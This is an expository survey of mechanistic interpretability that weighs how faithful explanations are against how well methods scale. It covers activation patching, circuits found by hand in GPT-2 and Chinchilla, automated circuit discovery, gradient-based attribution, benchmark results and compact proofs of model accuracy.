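# Scalability and faithfulness in interpretability: from reverse-engineered circuits to trained explainer models

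## Faithfulness, scalability and the trade-off between them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Anyone who has a model can read all its weights, compute its output for any input and change any number inside it. However, the network learned its procedure in training rather than from an engineer's instructions, and a person cannot understand that procedure by reading billions of weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as a reversal of the natural sciences. Physicists look for mathematics that fits what they observe, while interpretability researchers start with the complete mathematics and run experiments to make sense of it.

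Interpretability methods range from tracing one behaviour through a model's components by hand to training a second language model that can describe the first model's internal states in English as often as needed. These methods differ in scalability and faithfulness. A method is scalable if the labour and compute per explanation grow slowly with the size of the model and the range of behaviour to explain. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Explanations that take less labour and compute tend to be less faithful, and researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

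### Activations, features and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into probabilities for the next token. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position on its own. Both parts read from the vectors and add their results back instead of overwriting them. The running sum is called the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Layers pass results to one another through this stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that the models write features into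 small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from there.

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer and one token position. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that activations represent, often as a direction. The further the vector points in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. It would be most convenient if each feature had its own neuron, which is a single entry in a layer's vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires for red and another for a left-facing curve. In real networks, a neuron may respond to both cats' legs and cars. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an online essay, describes a 2013 study of vision models by Szegedy and colleagues in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret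 than random mixtures of neurons.

Training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks trained on synthetic data, in one case with five features and only two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two. Superposition causes interference between features. If five directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so measuring one feature along its own direction also picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of any active neighbour. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the error seldom matters, and a nonlinear step can filter some of it out.

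Superposition is one cause of neurons with several meanings, but not the only one. Even when two neurons could each represent one of two features, the features may lie at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes, so that each neuron responds to both features. In either case, the single neuron is the easiest unit to inspect but often the wrong one, and finding better units takes labour or compute.

### What faithfulness is, and what it is not

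In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce sensible reasons for a model's decision, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the model. The worst case, in their view, is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful reason for it. They conclude that human ratings cannot count as evidence of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation.

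An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly based its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve even though the highlights are arbitrary by design. Better user performance is therefore a good reason to adopt an explanation tool but a poor reason to believe its explanations. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, plausibility and utility as complementary dimensions, and notes that researchers measure them differently for different types of explanation.

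Completeness also needs its own term, because an explanation may be right about everything it covers and still leave out the part that matters. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) borrow a definition from mathematics, under which an explanation is complete if every valid statement about its subject can be proven or tested. They argue for a conversational approach in which a model teaches the user about itself, but concede that this approach may be incomplete and miss, for instance, some behaviours of a deceptive model. For safety-critical uses, they consider methods that inspect the model's internals a better fit.

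The hardest distinction is between describing a model's behaviour correctly and describing its mechanism correctly. Two programs can both add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one by keeping a running total and the other by computing n(n+1)/2. For n = 100, both return 5,050, but the first passes through 1, 3, 6 and 10 on the way, while the second computes 10,100 and halves it. No test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart, yet a description of how the first works is false of the second. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. These programs violate that assumption, whose merits Jacovi and Goldberg left for later discussion.

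Ayonrinde and Jaburi build their account on this difference. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, while explanatory faithfulness requires their intermediate states to agree. If an explanation implies a state sᵢ at each layer i, and the model's actual activations there are xᵢ, then the explanation is explanatorily faithful over some distribution of inputs to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches xᵢ. This definition rests on the claim that a model that generalises contains structure of its own. In their view, researchers are trying to recover the "ur-explanation", an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of that structure. Anyone who views networks purely as black boxes has no such target and can only compare outputs. The ur-explanation need not be elegant, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some of it may consist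 of memorised answers or a collection of faulty heuristics.

*Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), describes a case where this problem came up in practice. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same algorithmic task and produced what looked like valid explanations of the same model, but their mechanisms contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. To choose between rival explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, with a formula for many of them. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data given the explanation, and fruitfulness is the same probability for data that nobody had seen when the explanation was made. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit increases its log accuracy minus its complexity. But if the data contain only outputs, a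 false mechanism that is equally simple and gives the same outputs will score as well as the true one.

Interventions provide better evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) use as their benchmark an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably have failed if the explanation had been wrong. However, the features belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate the original, and Šekrst and Geld stress that matching outputs cannot show that the substitute's parts correspond to parts of the original.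 In their view, the swap reduces this problem because it changed the original model's own answer, but it does not remove it.

Two difficulties remain with the definition. The first is that "closely matches" doesn't specify how closely, or by what measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that every interpretation of a network assumes a chosen precision and metric, and that the choice depends on the purpose. A guarantee about a safety-critical system requires much closer agreement than a rough attempt at steering. Jacovi and Goldberg reached a similar position by arguing that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. They think strict faithfulness will likely never be found, and recommend grading faithfulness by degree instead, for each model and task or for regions of the input space.

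The second difficulty is that explanations in words can't be compared directly with activations. A sentence such as "the model is planning a rhyme" implies no particular vector at layer 12. Its individual claims can still be tested, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, hold that an activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activation can be made to misrepresent the property. To meet the third condition, an intervention must predictably lead the model to treat an input as having the property when it does not. A description can easily meet the first condition but fail the second, because an activation may contain information that the model never uses.

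### Four costs

Scalability is no simpler, because a method can be demanding in at least four ways. The most obvious is the human labour it requires. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several cases where researchers successfully worked out circuits (sets of components that together carry out one behaviour) by hand, but notes that such methods have been hard to extend to new models and tasks.

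An interpretability tool takes compute to build, once for each target model (the model under explanation), and more compute to produce each explanation. If building the tool costs B, and each explanation costs c in compute and h in labour, all in the same currency, then the average cost over N explanations is B/N + c + h. A tool with a large B may therefore be worth building for an auditor with a million activations to read, but not for somebody with a single puzzling prompt. The compute for each explanation can also be prohibitive. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, notes that many techniques need heavy computation or repeated runs of the model, and that token-by-token or layer-by-layer explanations often become impractical for real-time use on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

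The fourth factor in scalability is the range of questions that a tool can answer. A linear probe is a linear classifier that detects one property in activations, such as whether the text is in French. It is quick to train and takes very little compute to run, but it answers only that one question. Each new question needs new labelled examples and another probe.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes far more work to build than to use. As Šekrst and Geld describe it, an NLA consists of two adapted copies of the target model. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the original vector. Building an NLA requires supervised training and then reinforcement learning, but no human annotators. After that, each new explanation requires generating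 only a few more lines of text. Each NLA that Anthropic has described covers only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram of feature influences used in the Dallas experiment, also takes work up front because it needs a substitute network. According to Šekrst and Geld, it then takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt.

This comparison is qualitative, and the NLA still requires labour. Anthropic reads NLA outputs for their general themes and corroborates findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. An estimate of the cost per explanation is too low if it leaves out this work.

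### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is a common way to compare methods that differ on several measures. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of methods that no other method dominates. The four methods below and their numbers are invented.

| Invented method | Compute per explanation (GPU-minutes) | Faithfulness on a shared test (0 to 1) |
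|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.95 |
| B | 60 | 0.80 |
| C | 90 | 0.70 |
| D | 1 | 0.50 |

On these two columns, method B dominates method C because it is both cheaper and more faithful. A, B and D form the frontier, which does not rank them. A regulator might want A, while a team that scans millions of activations might have to settle for D. Now suppose that B takes two hours of an expert's time for each explanation and that C takes none. If we add labour as a third measure, B no longer dominates C, and C is back on the frontier. Four costs and faithfulness make five measures, and a method that beats all others on any one of them cannot be dominated, so a claim that a method is "on the frontier" means little unless its author names the measures.

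Published Pareto frontiers use quite different axes. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) examines the trade-off between the accuracy of a simplified stand-in model and its explainability. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a search for single interpretable neurons, reports that its procedure dominates two other probing methods on surprisal and selectivity, neither of which measures the resources a method requires. Been Kim also gave a talk titled *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability* at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop.

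*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to measuring a curve of speed against quality, though only for methods that divide a prediction among the columns of a table. It plots running time against a common quality score for three datasets and two models. In four of the six cases, the Sampling Owen method is on the frontier, meaning that no other method tested is both faster and better scoring. On a dataset about adult incomes, it is on the frontier for one model but not the other, so the frontier depends on the model being explained even when the quality score is the same.

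No single score covers all the methods for explaining language models. Researchers judge a circuit by how intervening on it changes the model's output, a substitute network by whether its outputs match the original's, a neuron label by how well it predicts when the neuron fires, and an NLA by how much of the variation in activations can be reconstructed from its English descriptions. Šekrst and Geld point out that this last measure compares vectors, not claims. A method's score on one of these scales can't tell researchers how it would do on another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find metrics for particular methods and for particular synthetic tasks, but no framework that compares explanations from different methods across a wide variety of tasks. To measure the trade-off between faithfulness and scalability, researchers still need to run the main methods on the same model, with the same questions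 and the same test.

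## Finding circuits by hand and by automated search

To find the circuit behind a behaviour, researchers break the model into components, work out what each one does, and intervene on the model to check the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three steps for reverse engineering in general. In language models, the components are usually multilayer perceptrons and attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from selected earlier tokens to the current position. Automated search has made the relevant components far easier to find, but a person must still work out what they do.

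### Activation patching and circuit faithfulness

The basic tool is activation patching, which means replacing an activation with one from another input and measuring how the output changes. Suppose we want to know which attention heads help a model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs each such sentence with a corrupted copy in which a third name, such as Sally, replaces the second "John", making "Mary" and "John" about equally likely completions. A common measure of the output is the logit difference, here the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

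1. Run the model on the clean sentence and record the logit difference, say 3.5.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and save every activation. The logit difference is now 0.5.
3. Run the clean sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the value from the corrupted run. The model computes everything after that head as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference. If it is 1.5, corrupting this one head removed 2.0 of the 3.0 points that separate the two runs.

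Activations can also be copied from the clean run into the corrupted one, which may lead to a different conclusion about which components matter. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings "Mary" back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one is enough to disrupt the answer, and restoring only one has little effect. The result also depends on the replacement value. Some researchers set an activation to zero, but a component may never output zeros in normal use, so this can break the model even when the component is unimportant. Others use the component's average over many inputs, or its value on another real input, as in the steps above.

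Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they corrupt everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the measure, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component corrupted. In the example, m(M) is 3.5 and m(∅) is 0.5. If the circuit alone gives 2.9, its faithfulness is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Because the formula compares outputs, a circuit can also score 1 while its discoverers are wrong about what its parts do.

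### Two circuits worked out by hand

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads. It gives the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

The team worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head passes directly to another component while the other heads keep their original values. Three heads, called "name movers", directly raised the score of the right name. They copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The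 team then looked for the heads that make the name movers attend to Mary, and found four that reduce their attention to John. Those four depend on earlier heads that detect a repeated name. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and most of it carries out a simple procedure: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

On its own, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues did not report how many hours finding it took, but each class of heads needed its own patching runs and tests, and the team of five still omitted some checks for lack of time. The circuit explains only one behaviour on 15 sentence templates, and it leaves the multilayer perceptrons unexplained, although the model cannot do the task if researchers knock out every one after the first layer.

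The 87% was weak evidence that the circuit was complete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and devised a harder test, in which they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. Even counting each of the 26 heads as a single unit, there are about 67 million such sets, so they could only test a sample. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a search for the worst case found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. A circuit can also become more faithful by leaving out parts that the model has. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger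 circuit was off by 0.46.

The explanation predicted a new failure. If the model finds the answer by dropping the repeated name, it should struggle when both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

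Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with topics from school biology to accounting. They could not have studied this behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter version, which picks the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as chance, compared with 68% for the large model. They limited the study to six topics on which Chinchilla does well, and to the part of the task where the model gets from the right answer to its letter.

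Some of the tools scaled easily. A transformer's final scores are a sum of contributions from all its components, up to a scaling factor, so researchers can measure each component's direct contribution in one run. Out of 5,200 heads and multilayer perceptrons, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen topics. The 45 included "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output.

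The information these heads use was harder to identify. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress the vectors with which the heads choose a letter to three dimensions without harming performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should also work when the labels are random letters, such as O, E, B and P. With random letters, however, the compression recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the model's prediction error), so the guess was only partly right. The team also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them and let the rest of the model respond.

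Lieberum and colleagues also tried to write the heads' behaviour as a few lines of pseudocode, and found that making it easier to reason about made it less faithful. For example, the labels matter somewhat, though a variable name such as "item number" implies that they don't. They called the manual work very labour intensive and wanted future research to automate as much of it as possible.

### Corrections and causal scrubbing

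Later work revised part of the GPT-2 account. Two of the 26 heads lower the score of the right name, and Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model to hedge its predictions. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing studied one of the two on ordinary text and described its role as copy suppression, meaning that it lowers the score of words that the model would otherwise repeat from earlier in the text. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers, reports that copy suppression accounts for 77% of the head's effect on the model's loss, though a more specific version of the explanation accounts for only 30 to 40%. The original label described only what the head does to names in one kind of sentence. This is a common risk, because a head can have several functions and a study of one task may show only one of them.

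Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests claims about what a circuit's components do as well as which components belong to it. If some heads record only where the repeated name first occurred, replacing their outputs with those from another sentence should not change the model's behavior, as long as the repeated name is in the same place. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the four heads that reduce attention to John. When they took the heads' outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the names but reversed the positions, it fell to −0.99. Position therefore matters most, but the heads also carry information about the name, so the position-only hypothesis is false.

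Full causal scrubbing swaps activations throughout the model, working back from the output. It may replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another wherever the hypothesis implies that the two inputs are equivalent for that component. Components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get activations from random inputs. The score is the share of performance that remains. An ordinary faithfulness test is more lenient because it doesn't change the activations that enter the circuit from the clean input. Lieberum and colleagues say they used a simplified version of causal scrubbing when they patched their 45 components together.

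Well-known results can do poorly on the stricter test. Induction heads continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they raise the score of B. One participant in the dialogue estimated that replacing the real heads with code that does strictly this would recover only 10 to 20% of the loss caused by replacing the heads' output with its average. Another said this estimate matched their causal scrubbing results.

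The participants disagreed about how high such a score needs to be. One argued that explaining less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured against very simple word statistics, leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5. This was a ballpark figure, but the participant worried that even a 90% explanation might cover only behaviour that posed no safety concern. Another replied that the important differences between the two models probably lie in a few crucial places, and that some of the lost performance may come from crude interventions rather than a mistaken explanation. If the second view is right, a lower score is tolerable as long as researchers know which part of the behaviour they have explained, which they can't learn from an overall percentage.

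### Automated search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that most circuit studies follow the same routine. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly until they have removed everything that seems unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues automated only the patching, with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC).

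ACDC treats the model as a graph in which components are nodes and an edge means that one component's output feeds into another. It starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the value passing along each edge with the value from a corrupted run. It then measures how far the remaining graph's predictions are from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge, so a higher τ gives a smaller circuit. For example, if τ is 0.01 and the divergence is 0.050, ACDC deletes an edge whose removal raises the divergence to 0.053 but keeps one whose removal raises it to 0.120.

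Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found by hand. One was GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. The earlier manual study had found all 68, and these edges covered all five types of component in that study's circuit.

The algorithm was less reliable in other tests. On two tiny transformers that researchers had built to run a known procedure, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but found the exact circuit when it replaced them with zeros. In one case, the result depended on the order in which it examined the edges. Agreement with a manual circuit is also an imperfect standard, because the manual circuit may be incomplete, as the one for Mary and John was.

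ACDC replaces much of the manual labour with compute. It needs up to one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) for every edge, so larger models need more compute, both because they have more edges and because each pass is slower. Someone still has to choose the prompts and interpret the components that remain.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, avoids most of the forward passes. A gradient is the rate at which the measured output changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every activation in the model. Multiplying a gradient by the difference between an activation's clean and corrupted values gives an estimate of what the swap would do:

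estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

Activations are vectors, so the product is a dot product. For each pair of prompts, attribution patching takes a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges in the model. Exact patching of GPT-2 small would need a forward pass for each of its 32,491 edges. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, attribution patching needs roughly 8,000 times less compute. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that it also recovered known circuits better, on average over their tasks, than earlier automated methods, including ACDC.

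The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between the two activations, but neural networks are nonlinear. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If its input is −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, its output changes from 0 to 2. But its gradient at −1 is 0, so the estimated effect is (2 − (−1)) × 0 = 0, and the search would discard a unit that matters. At the clean point the gradient is 1, which gives an estimate of 3. This is too large, but it keeps the unit in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues describe a version that takes the gradient on the clean run, so it misses units whose gradient is 0 there instead.

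In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components. They changed the method to address both and devised a way to bound the probability that some misses remain. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. Second-order estimates use the output's curvature as well as its slope, which can help where the curve bends smoothly. But a ReLU has no curvature at −1 or 2, so a curvature term measured at either point would add nothing in this example.

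Hanna and colleagues used an existing remedy, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. With five equal steps from −1 to 2, the points are −0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0. The gradient is 0 at the first point and 1 at the other four, so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. With ten steps the estimate is 2.1, and it approaches the true value of 2 as the number of steps grows. Each additional step requires more passes through the model.

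Hanna and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the vectors for the words of the clean and corrupted prompts and runs the model on the blends, so one set of steps serves every edge. They found that five steps were enough, which makes the method about five times slower in theory than plain edge attribution patching (EAP). At the clean input, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and themselves is zero, and so is its gradient, so EAP can't use it as a measure. The gradient is no longer zero once the input changes, which lets EAP-IG use it.

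On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those found by EAP. Exact patching sometimes found more faithful circuits than either method. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit could share most of its components with a known one and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. Earlier evidence for attribution patching had rested largely on such overlap.

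### Benchmark results

Mueller and colleagues compared these methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. With each method, they built circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and plotted faithfulness against size. One of their scores is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so a score of 0 means that circuits of every size match the full model. The table gives this score for exact patching and the main gradient methods on two of the tasks, with random circuits as a baseline.

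| Method | Forward passes | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | Grow with number of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | Fixed number | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | Grow with steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | Grow with steps × layers | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

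Exact patching, which needs the most compute of the methods here, is best in one column and far behind in the other two. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have fallen behind because they had to run it on fewer examples. A more fundamental weakness, which the gradient methods share, is that it measures each edge alone, and the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when thousands are removed at once. On the larger models, exact patching was too slow to run.

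More compute did not always help the gradient methods either. EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average, but plain EAP did better on the harder science questions with Llama-3.1 8B. It scored 0.18 (lower is better), compared with 0.22 for EAP-IG with blended inputs and 0.37 with blended activations. All three methods scored 0.01 with the same model on the name task, which is one of the most studied in the field, so results on that task give too favourable a picture.

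The benchmark also includes a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check whether each method ranks the circuit's edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81, plain EAP 0.73 and exact patching 0.28. Even the best method therefore ranked a good number of edges outside the circuit above edges in it.

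In a competition on the same benchmark later that year, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team improved the results by averaging the scores of several methods, while another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign across samples of the data. The averaged scores did best at finding components that help the model to answer correctly, and the filtered circuits were especially good at matching its overall behaviour. The organisers did not compare running times, but the largest average required running four methods, one of which trains a mask over the model's edges.

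The benchmark has a separate track for testing claims about what the components do, which none of these scores measures. Researchers state a procedure that the model might follow and say where it stores each intermediate value. One hypothesis is that the model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. To test it, Mueller and colleagues run the model on a sum with no carry, such as 30 + 47, and copy the activations that supposedly hold the carry into its run on 17 + 25. If the hypothesis is right, the model should then answer 32 instead of 42. On Llama-3.1 8B, the best of their methods for locating the carry produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at the best layer, and 54% on average over layers.

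## Proofs that turn an explanation into a guarantee

Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness on a sample of prompts, so a high score cannot rule out failures on untested inputs. Under a stricter standard, an explanation counts only if it leads to a proven bound on the model's behaviour. The best candidates for such proofs are very small networks that perform a single mathematical task.

### A network that adds by rotation

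Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. They found that the network places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. For a frequency k, it turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wₖa and wₖb, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The attention heads and the multilayer perceptron then combine these using identities such as

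cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

The score for each candidate answer c is a weighted sum of the terms cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which all reach their maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network uses the five frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would leave very little margin. At k = 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. With all five terms weighted equally, that answer scores about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

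Sums of this form accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed all but the five frequencies in these sums from the scores, the loss fell by 70%, so the removed frequencies had been slightly harmful. Removing any one of the five made the loss much higher.

Nanda and colleagues described the algorithm as fully reverse engineered, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that this analysis identified the multilayer perceptron's inputs and outputs without showing how its neurons compute the outputs from the inputs. The earlier analysis also took a lot of manual effort and doesn't transfer easily. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same task. Networks that multiply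 instead of adding seemed much messier until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them with another transform and found that they reduce multiplication to addition.

### Compact proofs

The addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can prove its exact accuracy by running them all. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations to make such proofs shorter.

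Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is an argument that a certain calculation on a model's weights never overestimates the model's accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of that calculation for one model, which gives the lower bound on its accuracy. The record makes up almost all of the proof, so they measured length in arithmetic operations. Because the argument holds for any weights, the guarantee is true even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation leads to simplifications that lose too much information, which makes the bound low.

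Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no multilayer perceptron, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the integer just below it, and copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers has little effect.

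The "cubic" strategy relies on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose the model answers 50 for every sequence that ends in 20 and contains only 50, 20 and 7, and for every such sequence with 12 in place of 7. Then it must also answer 50 for the sequence 7, 12, 50, 20. Checking sequences with at most three different numbers is therefore enough, and the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

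The "subcubic" strategies go further by treating all numbers well below the maximum as a group and assuming the worst about them. They also take the worst case of different parts of the model separately, which can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds k to a score and another subtracts k, where k can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases add up to −10. Gross and colleagues got closer to the true worst case by moving the shared variation from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. The table gives the average results for several strategies.

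| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without moving shared variation | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Subcubic, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Subcubic, with the cheapest error bounds | 2 million | 28.3% |

The cubic strategy needs about 4 million times less compute than brute force and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The main subcubic strategy needs 16 times less compute than the cubic one, but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. These three strategies form the frontier in the table. The others reduce the compute needed for some parts of the model, but Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the part that copies numbers to the output, so the total compute hardly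 falls.

An explanation saves more compute when the inputs are longer. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 10²¹ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic strategy proved in under two minutes that the model's accuracy was at least 88.4%.

These figures cover only the computation needed to check a proof. The subcubic proofs rely on a table of how far the other numbers must be below the maximum for the model to answer correctly. The team's simple method of computing that table took longer than brute force, although they expected it to be easy to speed up. People also had to interpret the model and devise the proof strategies, but could then reuse those strategies on hundreds of other models.

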